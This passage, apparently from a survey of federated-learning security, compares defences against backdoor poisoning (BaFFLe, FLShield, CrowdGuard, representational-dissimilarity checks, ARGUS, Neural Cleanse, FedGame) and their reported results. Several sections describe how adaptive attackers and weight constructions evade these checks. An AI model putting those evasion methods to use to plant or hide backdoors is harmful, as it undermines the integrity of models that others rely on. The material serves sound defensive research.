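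Accuracy on 100 images fluctuates more than accuracy on 1,000, so the larger number is not an advantage in itself. Suppose an honest round changes 20 answers, two in each class, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The number of correct answers then typically moves by about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ in total, but only by about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ within a class. A loss of 8 correct answers is 1.8 times the usual movement of the total and 5.7 times the usual movement for cars. Counting by class helps because it leaves out the changes in the other nine classes. A server that checks ten classes also has ten chances of a false alarm, so it needs a somewhat stricter threshold, but 5.7 times the usual movement is large enough to allow for one.

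Counting errors by true class only works if most of them fall in one class. If the 8 wrong images came from 8 different classes, each class would have one more error and none would stand out. Counting by predicted label could still help, because if the model called all 8 images birds, the number of images wrongly labelled "bird" would rise by 8.

### How clients vote in BaFFLe

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use both kinds of count to test each new global model:

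1. The server averages the updates as usual, which gives a candidate global model.
2. It sends the candidate to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the models it accepted most recently, usually 21 of them.
3. Each client runs all these models on its own labelled data and records how the errors in each class changed from one model to the next.
4. The client votes to reject the candidate if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
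5. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous global model.

For step 3, let $e_y(G)$ be the share of a client's images that belong to class $y$ and that model $G$ gets wrong, and let $a_y(G)$ be the share that $G$ wrongly assigns to class $y$. The client computes

$$v_y^{\text{source}} = e_y(G_t) - e_y(G_{t+1}), \qquad v_y^{\text{target}} = a_y(G_t) - a_y(G_{t+1})$$

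for every class, which gives 20 numbers in a ten-class problem. In the example with 1,000 images, the backdoor would contribute −0.008 to the source number for cars and −0.008 to the target number for birds.

The client treats these 20 numbers as a point in space and compares it with the points from earlier rounds using the *local outlier factor*, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. The factor is close to 1 for a point in the middle of a cluster and higher for an isolated one. With 21 accepted models, the client has 20 earlier points and uses the 10 nearest. It votes to reject the candidate if the candidate's factor is above the average for the last five accepted models.

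BaFFLe does not examine clients' updates individually, so it also works under secure aggregation. However, this means it cannot identify which client caused a bad result, and a rejection discards the honest updates along with the malicious one. Validators also have to download the earlier models, which in the experiments took about 200 MB per selected client before compression.

Some validators may themselves be malicious. If $m$ of the $n$ validators lie, the quorum $q$ must satisfy

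$$m < q \le n - m .$$

The first inequality prevents the liars from rejecting a good model on their own, and the second lets the honest validators reject a bad one without the liars' votes. But honest validators also make mistakes, because some have too little data on the affected class. Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe tolerates up to three liars among ten validators even if half of the honest ones judge wrongly. This seems too optimistic for the quorum of five used in their main tests. With three liars and half of the seven honest validators wrong, only three or four would vote against a poisoned model, so it would pass.

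### BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients with unevenly distributed data, ten of whom contributed in each round. A single attacker used model replacement to make the global model label cars with a striped background as birds. Training started from a model with more than 90% accuracy. After 20 rounds without an attack, the attacker acted in rounds 30, 35 and 40. Andreina and colleagues repeated the run five times and made sure no validator had images with the trigger.

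BaFFLe also let the server vote, alone or with the clients, and varied the server's share of the data. With a quorum of five and a history of 21 models, it caught every attack in all nine combinations. The table gives false alarms as a percentage of honest rounds.

| Server's share of the data | Clients only | Server only | Clients and server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
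| 1% | 2.9 | 13.6 | 2.9 |

The server raised far more false alarms than the clients, even when it had about ten times as much data as any one client. Voting probably explains the difference. If ten validators each wrongly rejected an honest model 15% of the time, independently of one another, five or more would reject it in only about 1% of rounds.

The perfect detection rate comes from at most 15 attacks per combination, and it depends on the history length. With ten more models in the history, the clients on their own missed 20% to 60% of the attacks.

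It is also unclear what the validators detected. They had no images with the trigger, so they must have noticed changes in ordinary predictions. But model replacement replaces the global model with one client's model, which reflects that client's mix of classes as well as the backdoor. The validators might also have flagged an honest client that scaled up its update in the same way. Andreina and colleagues do not report testing this, so their result is good evidence that BaFFLe detects model replacement, but weaker evidence that it would detect a backdoor introduced in smaller steps.

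The second dataset was FEMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. The attack on it was much less stealthy because the attacker tried to make the model misread an entire class. With a history of 21 or 31 models, BaFFLe detected nearly all these attacks, and the voting clients raised no false alarms. With a history of 11, it rejected nothing, so it raised no false alarms but missed every attack, even though an attack on a whole class should be the easiest kind to find by counting errors per class.

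Andreina and colleagues then gave the CIFAR-10 attacker full knowledge of the check. The attacker trained its model to misclassify only the trigger images, and tested it against BaFFLe's threshold on its own data. The clients and the server together still caught every attack. The clients alone missed 11% with one of the three data splits, and the server alone missed 33% with two of them. These rates are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from only nine attacks each. Still, they fit Andreina and colleagues' explanation that an attacker can control how its model behaves on its own images but cannot check the effect on the validators' images, which it does not have.

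### Loss per class in FLShield

Kabir and colleagues object that a server using BaFFLe may have to reject every round. In their main setup, 40% of clients are malicious. At that rate, if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, only about one round in 230 has no malicious participant. FLShield therefore tries to remove the malicious updates and keep the rest.

Testing each client's model separately did not work. Kabir and colleagues found that the defence failed when validators scored the submitted models directly, and they attribute this to the poor generalisation of models trained on a single client's data. FLShield instead tests blends of several updates. In one version, the server groups similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster. In the other, it makes one blend for each client $i$:

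$$E_i = G_t + 0.25\,u_i + 0.75 \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, u_j .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. They are larger for updates that point in a similar direction to $u_i$ and zero for updates that point away from it, so malicious updates tend to be blended with each other. Blending also makes it harder for a validator to reconstruct another client's training data.

Each validator $v$ measures how much the blend lowers the loss on its own examples of class $c$, written $D_{v,c}$:

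$$L_c(E_i, v) = \text{mean loss of } G_t \text{ on } D_{v,c} \;-\; \text{mean loss of } E_i \text{ on } D_{v,c} .$$

A positive value means the blend improved on the old global model. The server discards reports that differ too much from the others, averages the rest, and gives each blend the score of its worst class. It keeps the higher-scoring half of the blends, limits the length of the corresponding client updates, and averages those updates.

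Using the worst class follows the same reasoning as the car example. An attack on one class may have little effect on the average over ten classes, but it determines the minimum. When the attacker relabelled a whole class, the global model recognised 83.6% of that class's images if the defence used the minimum and 73.0% if it used the average.

### Backdoor results, and why loss works better than accuracy

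Kabir and colleagues tested the edge-case attack on Southwest planes, a backdoor on green cars, and a *distributed* backdoor, in which several clients each train on a different part of a patch trigger. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Backdoor and dataset | No defence | Malicious updates removed by hand | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, one blend per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
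| Distributed patch, Fashion-MNIST | 56.15 | 3.03 | 3.25 | 5.13 |
| Distributed patch, CIFAR-10 | 66.27 | 2.75 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Green cars, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Main-task accuracy under the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 was 78.94% with no defence and 79.06% with the malicious updates removed. A backdoor that worked two times in three therefore had almost no effect on total accuracy, but checking the loss for each class was enough to stop it.

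When Kabir and colleagues replaced the per-class loss in their score with per-class accuracy and reran the distributed attack, malicious and honest blends became indistinguishable. Even when an attacker relabelled all its cars as trucks, the server accepted 26% of the malicious blends using accuracy, compared with none using loss.

The validators' small datasets may explain part of this. Each CIFAR-10 client had 500 images and set 30% aside for validation, which leaves about 15 images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by almost 7 points. Loss can also change when no answer does. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, its answer stays the same but the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.22. A poisoned update that slightly lowers the probability of the right class on every car image, without changing any answers, would raise the loss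 that FLShield measures but not the error count that BaFFLe uses.

Kabir and colleagues also tested attackers who know how FLShield works and send false validation reports. The most successful of these attacks lowered the share of malicious updates removed by the server from 100% to 90%, but the backdoor still worked only 2.47% of the time. The filter for unusual reports is essential, because without it the server removed only 10% of the malicious updates under a label-flipping attack.

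### When there is no spill and no trigger-like image

Either method can work on clean data only if the backdoor changes how the model classifies the validators' images. The backdoor may cause the model to misclassify ordinary images of the attacked class, or a validator may happen to have images that contain the trigger.

*Spill* is plausible for a semantic backdoor. A network that learns to call a car in front of a striped wall a bird has to separate it from other cars by one detail of the background. If it learns the distinction imperfectly, it will call some ordinary cars birds too. A patch trigger is a much clearer cue, because no ordinary photograph contains the patch. FLShield nevertheless stopped the distributed patch attack, apparently because, as described earlier, the malicious clients had trained less on the main task. When Kabir and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples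 enough for the malicious blends to pass, the backdoor did not work even without a defence. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to attackers who cut back on ordinary training.

*Trigger-like images* are an argument for using clients as validators, because clients together have far more varied data than a server. But BaFFLe's voting rule makes this advantage hard to use. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, count 12 images in CIFAR-10 of cars with a striped wall. If these were spread at random over 100 clients, at least one of ten validators would have such an image in about 72% of rounds, but five or more would have one in only about 0.15% of rounds. BaFFLe requires five votes to suppress false alarms, so it would also ignore a correct warning from one or two clients.

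If there is neither spill nor a trigger-like image, counting by class does not help. The earlier bound on accuracy applies within each class. With $M$ the clean counterpart, $\tilde M$ the backdoored model, $R$ the trigger region and $p$ its probability,

$$\big|\text{Acc}_c(\tilde M) - \text{Acc}_c(M)\big| \;\le\; \Pr[x \in R \mid \text{class } c] \;\le\; \frac{p}{\Pr[\text{class } c]} .$$

With ten equally common classes, the right-hand side is $10p$, so counting by class can make the effect at most ten times as large. For a trigger that occurs in one of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the effect is at most 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of an image in a class of 100. For a patch that never occurs naturally, the effect is zero. The loss per class also stays the same as long as the model's probabilities on clean images do not change.

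### Uneven data and false alarms

The calculation with eight wrong cars assumed that honest updates change a few answers at random in every class. This assumption fails when clients have uneven data. Someone who mostly photographs dogs will submit a model that labels more animals as dogs, which improves accuracy on dogs and reduces it on cats. In a class-by-class check, the resulting errors can look just like those from a backdoor that makes the model label cats as dogs.

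BaFFLe reduces this problem by testing only the averaged model, in which the peculiarities of ten clients partly cancel out. The average still changes a lot early in training, and Andreina and colleagues warn that the check may reject honest models during this period and slow down learning. When they trained a model from scratch, they turned on the check only after about 500 rounds.

Validators have uneven data too. BaFFLe divides the errors in a class by the size of the client's whole dataset, so a class with three images cannot cause large swings. But a client with only a few images of cars can hardly detect a backdoor on cars, which is one reason honest validators disagree. FLShield deals with this by averaging within each class. Validators leave a class blank if they have too few examples of it, and the server fills the gap using the other reports. In a test where half of each client's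 images came from a single class, reports from clients with different main classes were almost as similar (average distance 0.0128) as reports from clients with the same one (0.0126).

That test used a label-flipping attack, as did the tests on other artificially uneven splits of data. The only backdoor test on naturally uneven data used loan records divided by US state. In that test, the cluster version of FLShield did about as well as removing the malicious updates by hand, but the other version did worse.

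FLShield also always discards half of the blends. In the version with one blend per client, the server would reject half of the clients even when every client is honest. Kabir and colleagues consider this partly a benefit, because the rejected updates are those that generalise poorly, and the global model was sometimes more accurate than one trained on all the honest updates. But clients with rare data are likely to be among those rejected. Kabir and colleagues do not report how accurate the final model is for these clients, the measure on which Krum did badly with the WOW planes.

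### Later tests by other groups

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) had much less success with BaFFLe. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who trains the malicious model to resemble an honest one, and the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. They argue that BaFFLe checks only a model's final outputs, which an attacker will always try to keep normal, and propose examining the hidden layers instead.

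Zhang and colleagues tested BaFFLe on three image datasets and two text datasets, with ten clients, four of them malicious in every round once the attack began. The triggers were a small square in images and a nonsense word in texts. BaFFLe lowered the average attack success rate by about 26 percentage points on evenly distributed data and 25 on uneven data, but the average was still above 45%. Success rates on individual datasets ranged from 2.7% to 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that BaFFLe relies on changes in prediction errors, so it can't detect an attack that keeps the errors on clean data the same.

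BaFFLe's poor results in these two tests reflect both a real weakness against patch triggers and unfavourable settings. Rieger and colleagues started from round 100, and Zhang and colleagues trained their image models for only 20 rounds, so both used a model at an earlier stage of training than Andreina and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues also used the same short history with which BaFFLe had missed every attack on FEMNIST.

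BaFFLe did better when Zhang and colleagues tested it on classifying Yahoo Answers questions with 20 clients. The attack success rate stayed below 10%, compared with up to 99.7% without a defence. However, the attack was not stealthy. With 40% of clients malicious and no defence, main-task accuracy fell to 10.5%, about the level of guessing among ten topics, so a check on total accuracy would have detected it too. BaFFLe's accuracy was also 3 to 6 points below that of Zhang and colleagues' own method, which removes individual clients. They attribute the gap to BaFFLe rejecting whole rounds.

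There is less independent evidence on FLShield. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports that 3DFed, an existing attack, partly got past it. The malicious models fell into different clusters, and the per-class loss scores of those clusters did not stand out. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested FLShield in a system with differential privacy, where clients add random noise during training to limit what their updates reveal about individual records. With 20% of clients malicious, FLShield reduced the attack success rate by filtering out honest and malicious updates alike, but main-task accuracy also fell.

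## Reading hidden activations instead of accuracy: CrowdGuard and later work

BaFFLe and FLShield look for backdoors in a model's predictions and losses on clean images. Each layer of a neural network also passes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next layer, and training can change these considerably while the final answer stays the same. The argument that clean validation data cannot reveal a backdoor assumes that the server looks only at outputs. If a backdoor also disturbs the activations on clean images, the server can use those same images to detect it by measuring activations instead.

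### How CrowdGuard compares models

Rieger and colleagues built CrowdGuard, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2024, on this idea. As in BaFFLe, clients do the checking because they have the data. But CrowdGuard sends them each other's individual models, from which a dishonest client could extract information about someone else's training data. The check therefore runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the machine's own operating system. Before sending a model there, the sender can verify remotely which program is running. One round goes as follows:

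1. Each client sends its encrypted model to a protected program on the server, which forwards all the models to protected programs on the clients.
2. Each client runs the current global model and all the submitted models on its own images and records the activations of every layer.
3. For each image and layer, the client measures how far each submitted model's activations are from the global model's. It uses both Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.
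4. It compares these distances with those of its own model, looks for outliers and votes on which models to reject.
5. The server combines the votes, discards the rejected models and averages the rest.

For step 4, let $d_l(x, m)$ be the distance for model $m$ on image $x$ at layer $l$, and let $j$ be the validating client's own model. The client computes

$$r = \frac{d_l(x,m)}{d_l(x,j)}, \qquad v = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2 .$$

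Suppose the client's own training moved the activations by 0.10. A model that moved them by 0.15 has $r$ = 1.5 and $v$ = 0.25, and one that moved them by 0.30 has $r$ = 3 and $v$ = 4. Squaring makes large deviations stand out. The client then averages $v$ over its images of each class. The network used for CIFAR-10 has six layers, so with ten classes each model gets up to 60 values for each type of distance.

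CrowdGuard uses principal component analysis to reduce these values to one number per model, the weighted combination that varies most between models. If all the models are honest, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. CrowdGuard compares the two sides using tests of the mean, the variance and the whole distribution, each at the 1% level, and adds two rules for single outliers. If any of these five checks raises an alarm, the client splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until there are no more alarms, which helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because their models may not form a single cluster.

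The protected hardware keeps the models confidential, but a malicious client can still influence its vote by feeding the program false data. The server therefore divides the lists of votes into two clusters, keeps the larger cluster, and adopts the most common list in it. A simple majority vote would be fragile because, with nine malicious clients out of 20, a single honest client that misses a poisoned model leaves only ten votes against it. In a test of this case, majority voting removed eight of the nine poisoned models and CrowdGuard removed all nine.

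### Perfect detection on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used those 20 clients, with 2,560 images each. The attackers tried to make the model misclassify cars in front of a striped wall, and trained their models with a penalty for moving away from the global model. CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as malicious or honest. It also did so when Rieger and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 5% to 45%, used pixel triggers, or divided the classes among clients in other ways. When all 20 clients were honest and eight of them had the same main class, it removed none of them. It failed only in the first round of training from random weights, when it could not distinguish malicious models from honest ones, but the backdoor did not work in that round either.

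Detection was also perfect on MNIST, but that result is weaker evidence because the attackers relabelled an entire class, which counting errors per class should also expose.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 tests the choice of statistic more directly. In a 2020 defence by Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind BaFFLe), clients also test each other's models on their own data, but judge them by accuracy. The table covers a single training round with very uneven data.

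| Defence | Main-task accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.0 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 61.5 | 80 |
| Clients check accuracy (Zhao and colleagues) | 61.2 | 100 |
| Krum | 63.8 | 100 |
| CrowdGuard | 62.0 | 0 |

Clean client data were enough to stop this attack when clients examined activations, but not when they examined accuracy. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Zhao and colleagues' method also adds noise to the models for privacy. The success rates are round numbers, so there were probably few trigger images, and the difference between 80% and 100% may mean little.

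Validating 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in protected hardware, including 19.7 seconds to run the models. It took 18.1 seconds on an unprotected processor and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. The number of transfers may be a bigger obstacle. If every client checks every model, 20 clients require about 400 model transfers per round, and 100 clients require about 10,000. Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind federations of a few large institutions, such as hospitals. For larger federations, they suggest using only some of the clients as validators, but an honest majority among the validators is then no longer certain.

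Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and trained their models to imitate the hidden activations of an honest model. CrowdGuard still caught them, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to the attacker not having the validators' images. Andreina and colleagues gave the same explanation for BaFFLe. However, every malicious model in the CrowdGuard experiments had a backdoor that worked 100% of the time before averaging, so the perfect detection rates may not extend to an attacker who builds up a weak backdoor over many rounds.

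### Comparing the arrangement of outputs

Zhang and colleagues run the check on the server, which therefore needs a small clean test set. Like a validation score, their method uses a model's final outputs, but it keeps much more of the information in them. The server picks 100 images from each class and runs every submitted model on them. For each pair of images, it computes the cosine distance between the model's two output vectors. Ten classes give 1,000 images and 499,500 pairs. The table of distances is called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, and it describes how the model arranges the images relative to one another.

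Two models can have the same accuracy and loss but different matrices. In this example, each vector gives the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck":

| Model | Output for a cat | Output for a dog | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.53 |
| B | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.94 |

Both models give the right class a probability of 0.8 on both images, so their losses are identical. But model A treats cats and dogs as more alike than model B does.

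The server compares two clients by the Pearson distance between their matrices $A$ and $B$, which is one minus the correlation of their entries:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(A,B).$$

It then applies the local outlier factor, which BaFFLe also uses, to clients rather than rounds, and removes any client with a factor above 1.5. It recalculates the factors after each removal because malicious clients with similar models can hide one another. Uneven data move honest clients further apart, so the method can also lower the threshold during a round. To guard against false alarms, it uses the largest average distance among honest clients in early training, which assumes that no attack has started by then.

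Zhang and colleagues tested detection on the same five datasets they used to test BaFFLe, with up to 40% of clients malicious. With evenly distributed data, the method found every malicious client and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the honest ones. With uneven data, it missed 0.6% of the malicious clients and flagged 1.6% of the honest ones. Spectral, an older method that trains a neural network to recognise unusual updates, missed 15% of the malicious clients in both cases and flagged about a quarter of the honest ones.

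In tests where 40% of clients attacked in every round, the new method's average attack success rate was 2.0% on even data and 1.5% on uneven data. The rates were 82% and 71% with plain averaging, and 57% and 62% with IRLS, which reduces the influence of clients with unusual weights. RLR did well on the simpler image datasets, but its CIFAR-10 model failed to converge. The new method usually reduced accuracy only slightly. One exception was unevenly distributed Fashion-MNIST with a logo trigger, where accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 86.7% under plain averaging.

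In the image experiments, however, honest clients trained for five passes over their data and malicious clients for ten, so the method may have partly detected the longer training. An honest client that also trained for ten passes would be a useful control. In the text experiments, all clients trained for one pass, but the attack was again not stealthy and reduced main-task accuracy by about 30 points.

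The method also found every malicious client in tests with semantic triggers, such as green cars, and in a test where attackers kept their loss and weights close to normal. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to reproduce an honest client's matrix. They argue that such an attacker would have to poison so little data that the backdoor would barely affect the global model.

### Must a backdoor disturb clean activations?

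Rieger and colleagues similarly claim that an attacker cannot disguise a backdoor in every hidden layer without weakening it. This is true of activations on *triggered* inputs, since a model cannot change its output without changing some step that produces it. But validators mostly run clean inputs, and a backdoor may not change the activations on those.

The layer construction from *Attack of the Tails* shows that the claim does not hold for all neural networks. Its weight change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta a = 0$ for every clean activation vector $a$, so CrowdGuard's distances and the dissimilarity matrix stay the same, and neither method can distinguish the model from its clean counterpart. Enlarging $\Delta$ so that the backdoor survives averaging does not change this, because $\Delta a$ is still zero.

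When $\Delta a$ is small but not zero, the effect on CrowdGuard's Euclidean distances has a simple bound. Let $h_G$, $h_M$ and $h_{\tilde M}$ be a layer's activations on a clean image in the global model, the clean counterpart and the backdoored model. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Big|\,\lVert h_{\tilde M} - h_G \rVert - \lVert h_M - h_G \rVert\,\Big| \;\le\; \lVert h_{\tilde M} - h_M \rVert .$$

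If the backdoor shifts the activations by 0.01 and the validator's own training moved them by 0.10, the ratio $r$ changes by at most 0.1. Honest clients with different data may well differ by more than that. A small shift can still be visible if it affects many layers and classes in the same way, because principal component analysis combines all these values.

The attacker also has to achieve $\Delta a = 0$ on images it has never seen. A client with only pictures of dogs can hardly know which activations cars produce. Uneven data may therefore make this construction harder, though it also makes honest models more varied. The experiments support the claim that backdoors planted by ordinary training, even with penalties for deviating, tend to leave traces in clean activations, which is narrower than what Rieger and colleagues claim.

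These traces may be limited to part of the network. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes it as well documented that backdoors concentrate in a small subset of layers, although this refers to weights. CrowdGuard records activations from every layer so that an attacker cannot exploit an unchecked one. FLARE reads only one layer, and it did not stop the attack by Yang and colleagues. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that an attacker can make a network represent triggered inputs much like ordinary ones. This suggests that activation checks may have less to detect, although they tested neither CrowdGuard nor the dissimilarity method.

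### Gradients on clean images

Clean images can also provide gradients, which describe how a model's outputs would change if its weights or inputs changed. Gradients can reveal weights that have no effect on the clean activations themselves. In the layer construction, let $W$ be the layer's original weight matrix and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. During training, the signal that this layer passes back to earlier layers is

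$$(W + \Delta)^\top g = W^\top g + \Delta^\top g .$$

The second term can be non-zero on a clean image even though $\Delta a = 0$, so gradients may expose the backdoor when reading activations would miss it. This is not guaranteed, because the term disappears if it reaches only units that are inactive on clean images.

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) use gradients of this kind in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*. The server trains each submitted model to do worse on clean images and compares how the models respond. Their detector, SURA, repeats these steps on the same ten images to strengthen the response. Across six attacks, it outperformed other methods that used the same amount of data and nearly matched methods that used far more. In networks with batch normalisation, the repeated steps also change the running averages, which can distort the measurement.

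Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, use gradients with respect to the *image* to detect backdoors in learning without a server, where each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours. In their system, ARGUS, each participant runs every model it receives on at most one of its own clean images per class, then searches for a small patch that makes the model predict a particular class. If a patch works often enough, the participant asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar one, and rejects the model if enough of them did.

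The second step is needed because honest models trained on uneven data also yield patches that work. If most of a participant's images show dogs, its model will tend to predict "dog", and a neighbour may mistake this for a backdoor. Neighbours find similar patches when a trigger has been planted, but different ones in an honest model, because their searches start from different images. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, participants rejected 82% of all models when they relied only on their own search and 14% when they consulted their neighbours.

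With two attackers among 16 participants and moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 72.4% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 53.3%, close to the 54.7% that participants reached when they rejected exactly the attackers' models. Without a defence, accuracy was only 43.2%, probably because the attackers ignored the models they received to preserve the backdoor. A check on accuracy might therefore have detected this attack too. Biswas and colleagues limit their method mainly to small patches. ARGUS does not cover semantic triggers, such as a car's colour, because its search cannot paste them onto an image.

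## Validating with a reconstructed trigger: FedGame

The checks on classes, activations and gradients mostly measure a backdoor's side effects on clean images. A server could test for the backdoor itself by running each submitted model on images containing the trigger. The server does not know the trigger, but it can search for one, as ARGUS does, because a small change to the input can push a backdoored model towards the attacker's label.

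### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) names theirs as the first method for reconstructing triggers. A trigger has two parts: a pattern $\Delta$, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ produces

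$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta ,$$

pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. For a given label $y$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the model gives label $y$, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The first term favors triggers that work on every image, and the second favors small ones. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that adding the trigger makes the model label more than 99% of the clean images as $y$.

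Such a trigger usually exists for every label, even in a clean model, because a large enough picture of a bird pasted over any photograph will make the model classify it as a bird. A backdoor makes the necessary change unusually small. Neural Cleanse therefore repeats the search for each label and looks for an outlier among the mask sizes. It divides each size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and treats a label as infected if the result is above 2 and the mask is small. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 14, 80, 85, 88, 90, 95, 97, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 92.5 and the median distance from it is 7.5. The result is 7.1 for the label with size 14 and at most 1.6 for the others.

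In tests on six backdoored image models, the index was above 3 for every model and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but were not exact copies of the originals. On a digit classifier, the reconstructed mask's size was 12 instead of 16. On a face-recognition model whose attackers had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, the reconstructed mask's size was 311 instead of 3,481, and it was in a different part of the image. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that many different patterns can activate the same backdoor. A server that only needs to tell clients apart can use any of them.

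### From a trigger to a weight for each client

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, applied this search to federated learning. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It averages all the updates with equal weights to get an auxiliary model, which it will not deploy.
2. It reconstructs a trigger and a target label $\hat y$ from the auxiliary model.
3. It stamps the trigger on its own clean images and runs every submitted model on them.
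4. It gives each client a *genuine score*, the share of stamped images that the client's model does not assign to $\hat y$.
5. It averages the updates again, using the scores as weights.

The auxiliary model is unprotected on purpose, so that a backdoor strong enough to survive averaging will be there to find. With $D$ for the server's clean images and $x'$ for a stamped image, the score and the new global model are

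$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[(G_t + u_i)(x') = \hat y\,\big], \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t + \eta\, \frac{\sum_i p_i u_i}{\sum_i p_i} .$$

Suppose the server has 500 clean images, and an honest model and a backdoored one differ in accuracy on them by 0.2 percentage points, or one image. When the server stamps the reconstructed trigger on all 500, the honest model gives the target label 40 times and the backdoored model 460 times, a difference of 420 images compared with one on the clean set. Their genuine scores are 0.92 and 0.08.

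If six of ten clients submit such backdoored models, their combined weight falls from 60% to

$$\frac{6 \times 0.08}{6 \times 0.08 + 4 \times 0.92} \approx 11.5\% .$$

That remainder could still matter if the attackers enlarged their updates, because the rule does not limit an update's length. But in their experiments, Jia and colleagues found that malicious clients' scores were almost always zero after a few rounds, so enlarging an update would have had no effect.

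The genuine score does not use the images' true labels, so the server can use images from outside the task, as long as the trigger works on them. However, the server needs the individual submissions for step 3. Under secure aggregation, it could still reconstruct a trigger from the average, but it could not tell which clients were responsible.

### The game and its guarantee

Jia and colleagues describe the defence as a game. Let $A$ be the set of malicious clients and $H$ the set of honest ones, and let $r_i$ be the number of poisoned examples that client $i$ adds, as a fraction of its clean data. The server chooses the trigger and label to reconstruct, and the attacker chooses the amounts $r_i$ and its own trigger $\delta$:

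$$\min_{\text{reconstruction}} \ \max_{r,\,\delta} \ \Big( \sum_{i \in A} p_i - \sum_{j \in H} p_j + \kappa \sum_{i \in A} r_i \Big).$$

The server wants low scores for malicious clients and high scores for honest ones. The attacker wants the opposite, but it also wants to poison more data, which strengthens the backdoor and tends to lower its score. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the attacker's two goals. Neither side can solve this problem exactly. The server does not know which clients are in $A$, so it uses the auxiliary model. The attacker has no access to the reconstructed trigger, so it estimates its scores with its own trigger.

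The attacker's objective is a questionable model of a clever opponent because it adds the genuine score to the amount of poisoned data. With $\kappa = 1$, the default in the experiments, a malicious client that poisons nothing gets an objective value of about 0.9. A client that adds as many poisoned examples as it has clean ones gets 1, even if its genuine score is zero and the server ignores its update. Jia and colleagues also tried smaller values of $\kappa$, and the backdoor still failed.

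They also prove a bound on the distance between the global model trained under attack and the one that FedGame would have produced without an attack. The proof shows that one round multiplies this distance by at most a factor $a < 1$ and adds at most $b$, so in the long run the distance is at most $b/(1-a)$, where

$$a = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu + 2\eta\gamma + \eta^2L^2 + 2\eta^2L\gamma}, \qquad b = \sqrt{2\eta\gamma(1 + \eta L + 2\eta\gamma)} + 2\eta r M .$$

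The theorem assumes that:

- the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$;
- no training example has a gradient longer than $M$;
- the total amount of poison, $\sum_{i \in A} r_i$, is at most $r$, and the same sum with each client weighted by its share of the average is at most $\gamma / M$;
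- $\mu > 2\gamma$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is below $(\mu - 2\gamma)/(L^2 + 2L\gamma)$;
- the attack changes each client's share of the average by a factor between $1 - r$ and $1 + r$.

Deep networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem does not cover the models in the experiments. Even where the theorem applies, its bound adds nothing when $r$ is 1 or more. Strong convexity and the limit on gradients already imply that any two models are at most $2M/\mu$ apart, and the theorem's bound is always larger than $2rM/\mu$ because $1 - a$ is smaller than $\eta\mu$. In the defence's best case, where FedGame reduces a malicious client's share to zero, the last assumption can hold only if $r$ is at least 1, so the guarantee is uninformative there.

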